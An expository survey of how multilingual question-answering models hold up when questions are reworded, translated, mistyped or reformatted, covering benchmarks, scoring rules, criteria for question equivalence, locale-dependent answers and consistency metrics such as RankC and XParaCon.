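# Robustness of multilingual question-answering models to changes in input form

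## Question answering across languages and the ways an input can change

Question answering is the branch of natural-language processing concerned with systems that answer questions asked in ordinary language. A multilingual model does this in more than one language. People may reword a question, ask it in another language, format it differently or mistype it, and a model that answers one version correctly may fail on another. The less often this happens, the more robust the model is to changes in input form.

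To study robustness, researchers take a question with a known correct answer, called the gold answer, and alter the input in a way meant to keep both the question and the gold answer the same. This alteration is called a change of form, and the resulting inputs are variants of the question. Robustness is how little the model's correctness drops when the form changes. Consistency is how often the model gives the same answer to the variants, whether that answer is right or wrong.

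### Four kinds of task

In extractive question answering, the model answers a question by marking a span, an unbroken stretch of words, in a given passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known test of this kind, *SQuAD*, from English Wikipedia. Crowdworkers read paragraphs, wrote questions about them and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity".

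In open-domain question answering, a system has to find a text that contains the answer before it can extract it. Given the question "What U.S. state's motto is 'Live free or Die'?", for example, it must first find a text that mentions New Hampshire as the answer. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) split this work between two components. A retriever compares the words and word pairs in the question with those in some five million Wikipedia articles and returns five articles. A reader then gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in those articles one score as the start of the answer and another as the end, and outputs the span of at most 16 tokens with the highest product of start and end scores. A change of form can cause errors in either component. A misspelt name may lead the retriever to return the wrong articles, and the reader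 may pick the wrong span even when the articles are right.

In closed-book question answering, a model has to answer without a supporting passage or a search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares this to a closed-book exam, where students have to memorise the material beforehand. The paper's model, Google's T5, is given only a question, such as when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born, and has to produce the date, in January 1882, from information stored in its parameters during training.

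A multiple-choice question comes with its possible answers: "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra (C) Melbourne (D) Perth". The model has to pick B.

### How evaluators score an answer

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey of open-domain question answering, add that what counts as correct depends on the use and the implementation. Correctness is usually clear for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers require a rule for deciding when they match the gold answer. Two rules that Rajpurkar and colleagues applied to their test have become standard.

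Exact match gives a point if the prediction is identical to one of the gold answers once punctuation and articles are gone, and nothing otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the prediction's tokens that also occur in the gold answer, with recall, the share of the gold answer's tokens that occur in the prediction:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

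Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so the gold answer has four tokens and the prediction has two, both of which appear in the gold answer. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several gold answers, the highest F1 is used. The two monsoon answers come from human annotators who agreed on the substance but differed over how much to highlight. Such disagreements account for most of the points humans lose on the test, where they score 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

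These rules are for English. Other languages have different articles or none, and Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the number of tokens depends on how the evaluator chooses to split the text.

Exact match rejects even more correct answers when a model writes its answer instead of copying it from a passage. Roberts and colleagues examined 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong. Twenty differed from the gold answer only in phrasing (for example, "April 15" and "April 15th"). Another twenty were correct but missing from the gold list, and seventeen were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or article behind them. After adjusting for these cases, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, whereas automatic scoring had put their best models in the mid-thirties.

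Multiple choice avoids the matching problem, but it leaves open how the evaluator gets a choice out of the model. One way is to have the model write something, either the answer itself or only the letter; Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a test of sensitivity to changes of form, asked for the letter. This is generation. The other way, likelihood scoring, has the model write nothing. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so the evaluator feeds in the question q followed by each option a₁, a₂ and so on, and takes as the model's answer

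the option aᵢ for which log P(aᵢ | q) is highest.

The method takes little compute and gives the same result each time. However, P(aᵢ | q) is the probability of one exact string, computed token by token, so it depends on how the option is worded as well as on whether it is true. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two Portuguese words for a bus, "ônibus" and "autocarro". A model trained mostly on Brazilian text will assign a higher probability to "ônibus", and will score lower if the test uses "autocarro".

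Their experiment compared two small models of a billion parameters each, one trained on English web text and the other on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had seen the same facts. Each model then answered school science questions from ARC-Easy in its own language. Under likelihood scoring, the English model got 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. When the models had to write out their answers after five worked examples, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Correcting the likelihood scores for the length of the options, a common adjustment because every extra token lowers the total, widened the gap. The two methods clearly do not measure quite the same thing, since both models scored much lower when they had to write. Still, if the Spanish model really knew less science, some of that difference should have shown in the written answers too.

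### How one model comes to answer in many languages

Until a few years ago, developers usually built multilingual question-answering models from a multilingual encoder, a network that turns each token of a text into a list of numbers representing it in context. They trained the encoder on raw text in many languages by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples of the task. For extractive question answering, these examples were mostly in English and came from SQuAD, and the network learned to score each token as a possible start or end of the answer.

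Multilingual BERT (mBERT) was trained in this way on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Its training neither labels the language of a text nor encourages similar representations for a sentence and its translation. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) found that skills still transferred between languages. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which was in Arabic script, mBERT labelled parts of speech in Hindi, which was in Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy. Accuracy from English to Japanese was only 49%, possibly because the two languages order their words differently. Pires et al. suspect that numbers, web addresses and other strings common to all languages help bring the representations of different languages closer together. Tagging parts of speech is simpler than answering questions, but such models generally transfer skills better between some language pairs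 than others.

XLM-R followed within months. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, and it beat mBERT by 13 F1 points on *MLQA* (2019), an extractive test in seven languages. They also found that training a network of fixed size on 100 languages instead of 7 lowered average accuracy on a cross-lingual inference test from 71.8% to 67.7%, because the languages had to share the same capacity. A larger network reduced the drop.

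Zero-shot transfer means training a model on a task in one language and testing it in another, without training examples in the second language. This differs from zero-shot prompting, which means asking a model a question without including worked examples in the prompt. Two alternatives to zero-shot transfer use machine translation. In translate-train, developers translate the English training data into the target language and fine-tune the model on the result. In translate-test, they use a model trained in English and translate the user's input into English before the model answers.

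Translate-train and translate-test are both awkward for extractive questions. Translate-train has to find the answer span again in the translated passage, so *MLQA* put quotation marks around the answers in its training examples before translating them. Translate-test produces an English answer that must then be converted back into the user's language. In *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark that combines several multilingual tasks, translate-train outperformed zero-shot transfer with the same model wherever a strong translation system existed. On the harder question-answering tasks, zero-shot transfer still beat training on 1,000 examples in the target language, provided the English training set was larger.

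Roberts and colleagues point out that an encoder of this type cannot answer closed-book questions, because without a passage it has no span to mark. Large language models can answer them because they write text token by token, and since their developers train them on text in many languages, users can ask in whatever language they like. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, testing nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,742 facts in five languages, including English and Korean. Each model is given three worked examples and writes at most ten tokens, and its output counts as correct if it begins with the gold answer. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,471 questions about India in English and translated them into 19 Indic languages. A frontier commercial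 model scored highest by a wide margin. Among models with public weights, the general-purpose Gemma4 31B beat Sarvam 30B, a specialist in Indic languages, in every Indic language they evaluated.

The cross-lingual gap, the difference in accuracy between a question in one language and its translation into another, is harder to interpret for modern language models than it was for XLM-R. Researchers knew that XLM-R had learned the task from English examples. A modern model's training text may contain a given fact or style of question in one language or in a dozen, and developers seldom publish enough about that text for outsiders to check.

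### One question in many forms

The original form of the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" It is a good example because it has one short answer, Canberra, and a tempting wrong one, Sydney.

| Kind of change | The question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wording | Which city is Australia's capital? |
| Language | ¿Cuál es la capital de Australia? |
| Layout | The capital of Australia is ____. |
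| Typing errors | Waht is the captial of Australia? |
| Other script | Australia ki rajdhani kya hai? (Hindi in Latin letters) |
| Mixed languages | Australia ki capital kya hai? (Hindi with an English noun) |
| Added text | My cousin moved to Sydney last year. What is the capital of Australia? |

Transliteration is writing a language in a script other than its standard one, and code-switching is mixing two languages within one text. Layout includes more kinds of change than the table lists. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, put each of their questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. Reordering the options or adding a stray line break also changes the layout.

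Romanou and colleagues sort changes by the part of the input they affect, using four groups: manipulation of words (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces), special characters added at the beginning and end, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrase. The scheme omits translation and transliteration because they built it for tests in English. A user in Delhi may well combine several of the changes in the table in a single message by typing Hindi in Latin letters with an English noun and a typo.

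Unlike the other changes, translation usually changes the gold answer too. "Canberra" stays the same in Spanish but becomes "कैनबरा" in Hindi, so an evaluator who compares the Hindi answer with the English string by exact match will mark a correct answer wrong.

### Where the subject began, and why it matters

Work on robustness began with English reading comprehension. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that their baseline, a simple statistical model, did worse as the grammar of a question diverged from that of the sentence containing the answer, while human readers did equally well throughout. They suggested using the size of the drop to gauge whether a model generalises in the right way.

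Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, tested how models handle paraphrased instructions. They used decaNLP, a benchmark that frames ten language tasks as question answering, and had crowdworkers paraphrase the fixed question of seven tasks, 100 times each. They excluded tasks whose question differs from example to example, such as SQuAD. On the resulting set, PQ-decaNLP, the summed score of MQAN, the model designed for the benchmark, fell from 385.1 to 245.0, while that of the newer T5 fell from 430.8 to 388.7. These sums combine quite different measures, so the results on a single task are easier to interpret. When the question "Is this sentence positive or negative?" was paraphrased, MQAN's score dropped from 86.4% to 23.4%. Restoring the original order of "positive" and "negative" in the paraphrases raised it to 61.6%, so the model had apparently memorised the positions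 of the labels. T5 lost little more than a point on that task. Training MQAN on paraphrases raised its summed score on new ones to 370.9.

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) released *TextFlint*, a toolkit for English and Chinese text with 20 changes for any task and 60 for particular tasks. Some changes rewrite whole sentences, for instance by translating them into another language and back, while others replace words with synonyms or imitate typing errors. They ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models and systems, and nearly all the models and systems performed markedly worse on the changed text. The largest drops they report, over 50% for BERT, come from tasks such as finding names in a text, so they are weak evidence about question answering.

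Those models are long out of date, but the reasons for testing robustness have not changed. One practical reason is that, as Liu and colleagues remark, people outside a laboratory rarely ask multiple-choice questions; they ask open-ended questions or want a claim checked. They also make typing mistakes, and a model that depends on clean, standard phrasing will serve them worse than its test scores suggest. Romanou and colleagues found that changes that kept the meaning lowered average performance on English tests by up to about 21%. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model of 2025, lost only about 2% from typos on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test.

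The other reason is that benchmark scores can depend on the form of the input. A benchmark normally includes each question only once, in what Janeiro and colleagues call "a single arbitrary phrasing", and people then rank models by differences of a point or two. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change of form altered the ranking of six open-weight Llama and Qwen models in 63% of cases. In a multilingual benchmark, the translator's phrasing is just as arbitrary as the original author's. If a model scores five points lower in Spanish than in English, the cause may be the model, the translation or the scoring method, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

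## When two inputs ask the same question

A lower score on a reworded or translated question counts against a model only if the new question is equivalent to the original. Researchers use at least three definitions of equivalence, which give the same result in easy cases but differ in quite a few others.

### Three criteria of sameness

Romanou and colleagues have the most practical criterion. They accept a change if the gold answer stays the same and the input still contains everything needed to answer, even if the style or formality differs. The criterion works well for typing errors and stray characters.

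Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, count two questions as equivalent if the person asking wants the same information and the answers are interchangeable. They define interchangeability formally. Let l(q, a) be 1 if a is a correct answer to the question q, and −1 if it is not. Two questions q₁ and q₂ then have interchangeable answers if

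l(q₁, a) = l(q₂, a) for every answer a.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) require two inputs to have the same truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence is true, to count as the same question. A question is neither true nor false, so the criterion has to apply to its answers. Any given answer must be true for both questions in exactly the same circumstances.

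"What is the capital of Australia?" and "In which city does Australia's parliament meet?" are different questions with the same answer, Canberra. The pair therefore satisfies the formula and keeps the gold answer. But the two questions have different truth conditions, since a country's parliament can meet outside its capital, as the Dutch parliament does in The Hague rather than Amsterdam. The pair also fails the other half of Lauriola and colleagues' definition, because people asking the two questions want to know different things.

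Truth conditions can also be too strict a test of whether two inputs ask the same question. Lauriola and colleagues treat "Can you tell me what's the capital of Italy?" as a variant of "What is the capital of Italy?", although the first is literally a yes/no question. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola go further and accept "calories cucumber" as a variant of "How many calories in a cucumber?" The shorter input is worded like a search engine query and isn't a sentence, but it's clear what the user wants.

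Two yes/no questions can depend on the same fact but have opposite answers. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues reworded yes/no questions by substituting antonyms, among other changes. Changing "Is Canberra smaller than Sydney?" to "Is Canberra larger than Sydney?" changes the right answer from yes to no, and an evaluator who forgets to update the gold answer will mark a sound model as inconsistent. The researchers also added phrases that seek agreement, such as "isn't it?". These don't change the facts being asked about, but they hint at the answer the speaker hopes for, so it is debatable whether the intent is still the same.

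Replacing words with synonyms can change a question more than it seems to. Kostić and colleagues had a language model replace words in MMLU questions while keeping specialist terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The correct answer is still D, and the two phrases mean much the same in everyday English. But "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and a student who had learned it by that name would have lost the best clue.

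### From a changed answer to a failing

Robustness tests rest on a short argument:

1. The variants ask the same question.
2. A model that knows the answer would give it to every variant.
3. So a model that gets one variant right and another wrong has failed at something other than knowing the answer.

Lauriola and colleagues argue that when a model answers some variants of a question correctly but not others, this suggests it "cannot access and use its knowledge". They gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, five variants of each of 5,518 questions. It answered all five correctly for 621 questions, and some but not all of them correctly for another 868. If the argument holds, Mixtral had the knowledge to answer all 1,489 questions but failed to use it reliably for more than half of them.

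Campese and Lauriola claim that a model that answers even one of nine variants correctly has the knowledge to answer them all. One reason to doubt this is that a correct answer may be a lucky guess, because they instructed the models always to give their best answer and never to reply "Unknown". Suppose a model can narrow a question down to ten plausible answers but doesn't know which is correct, so it picks one at random each time. It will get at least one of nine variants right 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

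The model's answer may also change for reasons unrelated to form. Many models answer with some randomness, so the same input can produce different answers from run to run (response variance). Romanou and colleagues ran each input only once, so they treat their estimate of the effect of form as an upper limit. Lauriola and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reducing the randomness to almost zero.

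The argument also holds only for questions with a single right answer. If a question has several, a model can give a different one to each variant and be right every time. Lauriola and colleagues exclude such questions, along with subjective ones, from their measure.

### When the right answer depends on place

The correct answer to "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" may depend on the language in which it is asked. In English it is 11 years, for the World Trade Center in New York, but a Korean speaker may well be thinking of the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. Roh, Ju and Lee (2025), in *XLQA*, call a question locale-sensitive if its correct answer may vary with the regional, cultural or national context even though the intent stays the same. Versions of such a question meet only half of Lauriola and colleagues' definition, because they share an intent but their answers are not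 interchangeable.

Roh and colleagues took 3,000 English questions from existing tests and had GPT-4.1 translate them into seven languages. The same model then searched the web for an answer suited to each language, and human annotators checked the answers that conflicted. They classified 2,356 questions as locale-sensitive, which is 78.5% of 3,000, although the paper gives 73.9%.

Either figure is probably far too high. The paper's examples of conflict include "who is the coach for the Toronto Raptors?" and "who won America's Got Talent in 2015?", whose answers don't depend on where one lives. The coach changes over time, so sources from different times will give different answers. Another example, "who has the most Instagram followers?", is ambiguous because it could mean only people or any account, including Instagram's own.

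The scores also suggest that place is not the only factor. Averaged over all eight languages, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, got 42.7% exact match on questions without conflicting answers and 20.1% on questions with them. In English alone, its score fell from 59.1% to 37.7%. A lack of local knowledge about Korea or Vietnam can't explain the English drop, so many of the questions with conflicting answers must be harder, vaguer or out of date.

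Still, the answers to some questions depend on place. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who assists in childbirth?" One text describes Afghan home births, in which a grandmother usually delivers the baby. Another describes women in Burma whose doctors encourage Caesareans and set the date. The texts don't contradict each other, because they are about different countries.

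Their system, MIND, looks for such differences in the documents a question-answering system draws on. It generates a question from a passage in one language, retrieves passages on the same topic in the other, and has a language model answer the question from each. The model then assigns one of four labels: no discrepancy, contradiction, cultural discrepancy or not enough information. A contradiction means that the two answers are very unlikely to be true together. For instance, in the English and Spanish health documents they used, one passage links the contraceptive shot to a threefold risk of blood clots compared with a hormonal IUD, while another calls the shot safe right after giving birth. The question stays in one language throughout, so a mistranslated question can't cause the disagreement.

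Naming the place in a question would remove much of the difficulty. "Who usually assists in childbirth in rural Afghanistan?" should get the same answer in Spanish as in English, so a model that changes its answer is probably wrong in at least one language. If the question names no place, a difference between languages is only weak evidence of an error. XLQA offers some evidence that specifying the place helps. When the prompt stressed the locale, the average F1 of Qwen3 rose from 23.5% to 33.0%, although it hardly changed in English and fell slightly in Hebrew.

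### Maths problems with new numbers

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) turned 248 school maths problems into templates in nine languages, including English and Twi, and filled them with new names, new numbers or both. They also added an irrelevant sentence to some versions. They describe the resulting versions as "instantiations of the same question".

It is reasonable to count a problem with new names as the same question, because replacing Carla with Zainabu in a Swahili problem about sums doesn't affect the answer. But new numbers usually produce a new answer, so the problem fails all three criteria and is a new question of the same type.

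The distinction matters because changing a problem's numbers can lower accuracy much more than changing its names and adding an irrelevant sentence. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 96.4% on the original problems, 91.7% with new names and an irrelevant sentence, and 81.5% with new numbers. With new numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96.8% to 83.1%, and the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. These models ran with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting, which makes calculation errors more likely.

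Xu and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors on problems with new numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of the English problems and misunderstood the language in only 0.8%. In Twi, it made arithmetic errors on 10.8% of the problems and misunderstood the language in 39.2%.

Xu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a student who understands a sample problem should also solve it with other numbers. That is true, and changing the numbers is a good way to check whether a model has memorised a test. But it measures whether a method carries over to new problems, and a low score may just mean that the new sums are harder.

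### Should a medical answer depend on the language?

Disagreement over what counts as the same question has the most serious consequences in medicine. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found two groups of researchers who rarely respond to each other's work. One group wants the same answer in every language, while the other wants answers to reflect local practice.

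Most multilingual medical tests require the same answers in every language. Their builders translate an existing exam and keep its gold answers. Two of the tests that Bui and colleagues review, for example, extend a Spanish medical licensing exam to other languages and keep the Spanish doctors' answers throughout. The best argument for this approach is that a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and that wrong information can kill. Differences between languages may also reflect worse care rather than respect for local custom, which seems likely in a study that Bui and colleagues cite. Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 mental health tasks in Chinese and English, and the Chinese prompts led to more stigmatising answers and lower estimates of depression severity.

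The case for adaptation starts with differences between countries' medical guidelines. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, American guidelines combine bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with some fifty variables besides bone density, age and gender. Both draw on the same international research. Scoring against a single gold answer can therefore penalise good advice. Bui and colleagues describe how Dey and colleagues (2025) scored a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health with HealthBench, a widely used medical test. The chatbot lost points because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law.

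Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between consistency and adaptation. At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation. Among medical professionals, 57% chose adaptation in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Overall, 61% of language-technology researchers preferred consistency. Respondents could also answer "other", and Bui and colleagues assigned those answers to one of the two positions where they could and left out the rest. The survey didn't separate what a model should tell patients from how it should phrase it. It also can't show which policy is better for patients, and Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested this.

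Adapting answers to the language of the question can fail because language is a poor guide to which guideline applies. As Bui and colleagues themselves point out, a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model could ask where the user lives, or state which country its answer is for. For questions about how a drug works, it seems clearly right to expect the same answer in every language. For screening rules and treatment thresholds, a difference between languages is an error only if the question names the country or the model's answer is wrong everywhere. No existing medical test separates these two kinds of question, according to Bui and colleagues, so a consistency score from such a test mixes errors with legitimate differences.

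### How researchers check equivalence

Having people compare the variants is the most direct check, but it is slow, so researchers usually check only a sample. Campese and Lauriola inspected 150 English and 150 Italian variants and judged about 95% equivalent in each language. Romanou and colleagues had three experts label 35 examples per test for each of the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted function words.

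Language models can check far more examples. In the study by Romanou and colleagues, a model judged 100 examples for each combination of test and change and found that 99.8% kept all crucial information. But GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it may have missed the same shifts in meaning twice. Campese and Lauriola's automatic check accepted about 98% of the English variants but only 93% of the Chinese and Japanese ones, so a small part of the apparent gap between those languages and English may come from the variants.

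A common way to check translations is a back-translation filter. Roh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate each question into the target language and back into English, then asked a model whether the result matched the original. If a question failed in any language, they dropped it from all of them. The filter removed 10.8% of the translated items, many of which contained cultural terms or ambiguous expressions.

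Back-translation misses errors that are undone when the text is translated back. Campese and Lauriola found a Chinese variant in which the course of a river had become an academic course. Translated back into English, the wrong Chinese word could easily become "course" again, and the sentence would look fine. The filter can't catch the Twin Towers problem either, because the translation is correct but makes people think of a different building.

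A pair wrongly accepted as equivalent usually makes a model look less robust than it is. If 5% of the variants are faulty and a model scores 80% on the originals, the faulty variants alone can lower its score by up to four points (0.05 × 80), and by more if its original score is higher. By comparison, Kostić and colleagues found that scores on MMLU dropped by an average of 7.7 points with synonyms and 1.6 with changes in sentence structure. They report no human check of the synonyms, so an unknown part of the 7.7 points may come from options like "Ladder of necessities".

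Groups of variants make the problem worse. If each of nine variants independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, 37% of the groups will contain at least one faulty variant. One of Campese and Lauriola's examples shows how a variant can be faulty. The original question asks for the month and year in which the song "Welcome to Paradise" was first released, and the gold answer is December 1991. The variant, "'Welcome to Paradise' release date", omits "first". Green Day released a new recording of the song in 1994, and the largest model Campese and Lauriola tested answered October 1994, which they marked wrong.

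Faulty pairs can also make a model look more robust than it is. Some of Campese and Lauriola's variants accidentally contained the answer, which makes them easier than the original. And if the two inputs are different questions, a model that misses the difference and gives the same answer to both will count as consistent.

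## How robustness and consistency are measured

Suppose a researcher asks a model four questions, each in three forms: the original, a paraphrase and a version with typing errors. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% |

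A table like this is enough to measure robustness. To measure consistency, the researcher also needs the model's answers, because the three zeros for question C may mean that the model gave the same wrong answer three times or that it gave three different wrong answers.

### Accuracy drop and range

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original questions minus the accuracy on a variant. In the table it is 25 points for both the paraphrase and the typing errors. When there are several variants, Romanou and colleagues report the drop to the worst one and the range, which is the accuracy on the best form minus the accuracy on the worst. The two differ when a variant raises accuracy. For example, putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average from 78.6% to 76.8%, while putting spaces around it raised the average to 80.1%. The drop is 1.9 points and the range is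 3.3. Both figures can rise but not fall as a researcher tries more variants, so studies with different numbers of variants are hard to compare.

A more serious weakness is that gains and losses cancel out. If a model is tested on two questions and gets the first right only in its original form (10) and the second right only as a paraphrase (01), its accuracy is 50% on both forms. The drop and the range are then both zero, even though paraphrasing changed whether each answer was correct.

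### Agreement between answers

Pairwise agreement avoids the cancelling by comparing answers question by question. For a question with n variants and answers a₁ to aₙ, it is

agreement = (number of pairs i < j with aᵢ = aⱼ) / (n(n − 1)/2),

averaged over all questions. If a model answers "Canberra", "Canberra" and "Sydney", one pair out of three agrees. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, discuss the reverse measure, the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes between the original and a variant. They point out that it misses changes in confidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes and nothing has flipped.

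Agreement also depends on how many answers are possible. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so 50% agreement on yes/no questions may be due to chance. The phi coefficient, one of the measures Yang and colleagues use, accounts for chance agreement. It is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no answers, and it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for unrelated answers and negative if changing the input tends to reverse the answer.

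Some researchers count a question as consistent only if all its variants get the same answer. That makes the result depend on the number of variants. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested up to five paraphrases per question and found more distinct answers as paraphrases were added. Average pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem, because adding variants of the same kind doesn't change its expected value.

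For free-text answers, someone has to decide whether "1991" and "in December 1991" are the same. Campese and Lauriola replace this decision with a degree of similarity. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine between embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Their measure, Semantic Coherence, is the average over all pairs of answers to equivalent questions. For m groups of n variants each,

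Semantic Coherence = (1/m) × Σ over groups [ 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ over pairs i < j of cos(e(aᵢ), e(aⱼ)) ],

where e(a) is the embedding of answer a.

Like agreement, Semantic Coherence does not measure whether the answers are right. It can also score answers as similar because they share a topic, even when they state different facts. "December 1991" and "October 1994" will probably have similar embeddings because both are dates, although they contradict each other. "Canberra" and a long sentence naming Canberra may be further apart, although they give the same answer. Campese and Lauriola therefore also count how many of the nine variants of each question a model gets right. The two methods can give quite different results. The largest Qwen3 model had its highest Semantic Coherence in Vietnamese, but Vietnamese was among its three least consistent languages when measured by the count.

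### Comparing rankings between languages

Comparing answers between languages is also difficult because the correct answers look different in each language. In an early measure, Jiang and colleagues (2020) divided the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. This leaves out cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages, even though those answers are also consistent.

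Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, included them by comparing whole rankings. Each question comes with a fixed list of N candidate answers, translated into every language. The model's probabilities put the list in order, once per language. P@j is then the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. Their measure, RankC, is a weighted average of these shares:

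RankC = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N, with wⱼ = e^(N − j) / (e^(N − 1) + … + e⁰).

The weights fall steeply down the ranking, so the top counts most. The score for a pair of languages is the average over all questions.

In their worked example, a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. When prompted in English, it ranks them Italian, English, Russian. When prompted in Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The top candidate is the same, so P@1 is 1. Only one of the top two is shared, so P@2 is 1/2. All three candidates are on both lists, so P@3 is 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The consistency score is high even though the model's top answer is wrong in both languages, since the film is in English.

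Qi and colleagues treat a score of about 63% as high. With ten candidates, a model that always has the same top answer in both languages must score at least about 79%. The first weight contributes 0.63, and the rest comes from the shared top answer also counting towards P@2, P@3 and so on. A model can score above 63% even if its top answers match on only half the questions. If the top two candidates swap places and the rest keep theirs, the model gives a different answer in each language but still scores 37% on that question. If that happens on half the questions and the rankings match on the other half, the overall score is 68%.

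RankC is still in use, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). It needs a candidate list and access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be applied to freely written answers. Like likelihood scoring, it is sensitive to how the candidates are worded.

### The spread of accuracy across paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, a test of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, measures how much accuracy varies between wordings of the same question. Each question has three wordings, and the model answers each wording with the options in eight different orders. This gives three accuracies per question, such as 8/8, 6/8 and 3/8. Choi takes their standard deviation, averages it over all questions and converts the result to a logarithm:

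XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

Each extra point halves the average standard deviation, which is 0.25 at a score of 2 and 0.125 at a score of 3.

A model can score well on XParaCon by being consistently wrong. On maths questions, Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 34% and an XParaCon of 2.73, while Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 74% and an XParaCon of only 1.92. Llama's score is low partly because Choi used the same model to select the questions, keeping those where it got every option order right for one or two of the wordings but not for all three.

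Measures based on the spread of accuracy also don't distinguish between a model that repeats one wrong answer and one that gives several different wrong answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) attributes this objection to Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), who instead proposed an index based on answer probabilities.

### Splitting the variance in correctness

Romanou and colleagues ask how much of the variation in a table of ones and zeros comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much from changes of form. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets variant j of question i right and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the share of variants of question i that it gets right, and p̄ the share for the whole table. Each entry's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

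Yᵢⱼ − p̄ = (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p̄).

Now square both sides and average over the table. The cross term disappears because the differences Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ add up to zero for each question. This leaves

total variance = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term, the item part, is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second term, the prompt part, is zero unless the model gets some questions right in one form and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance.

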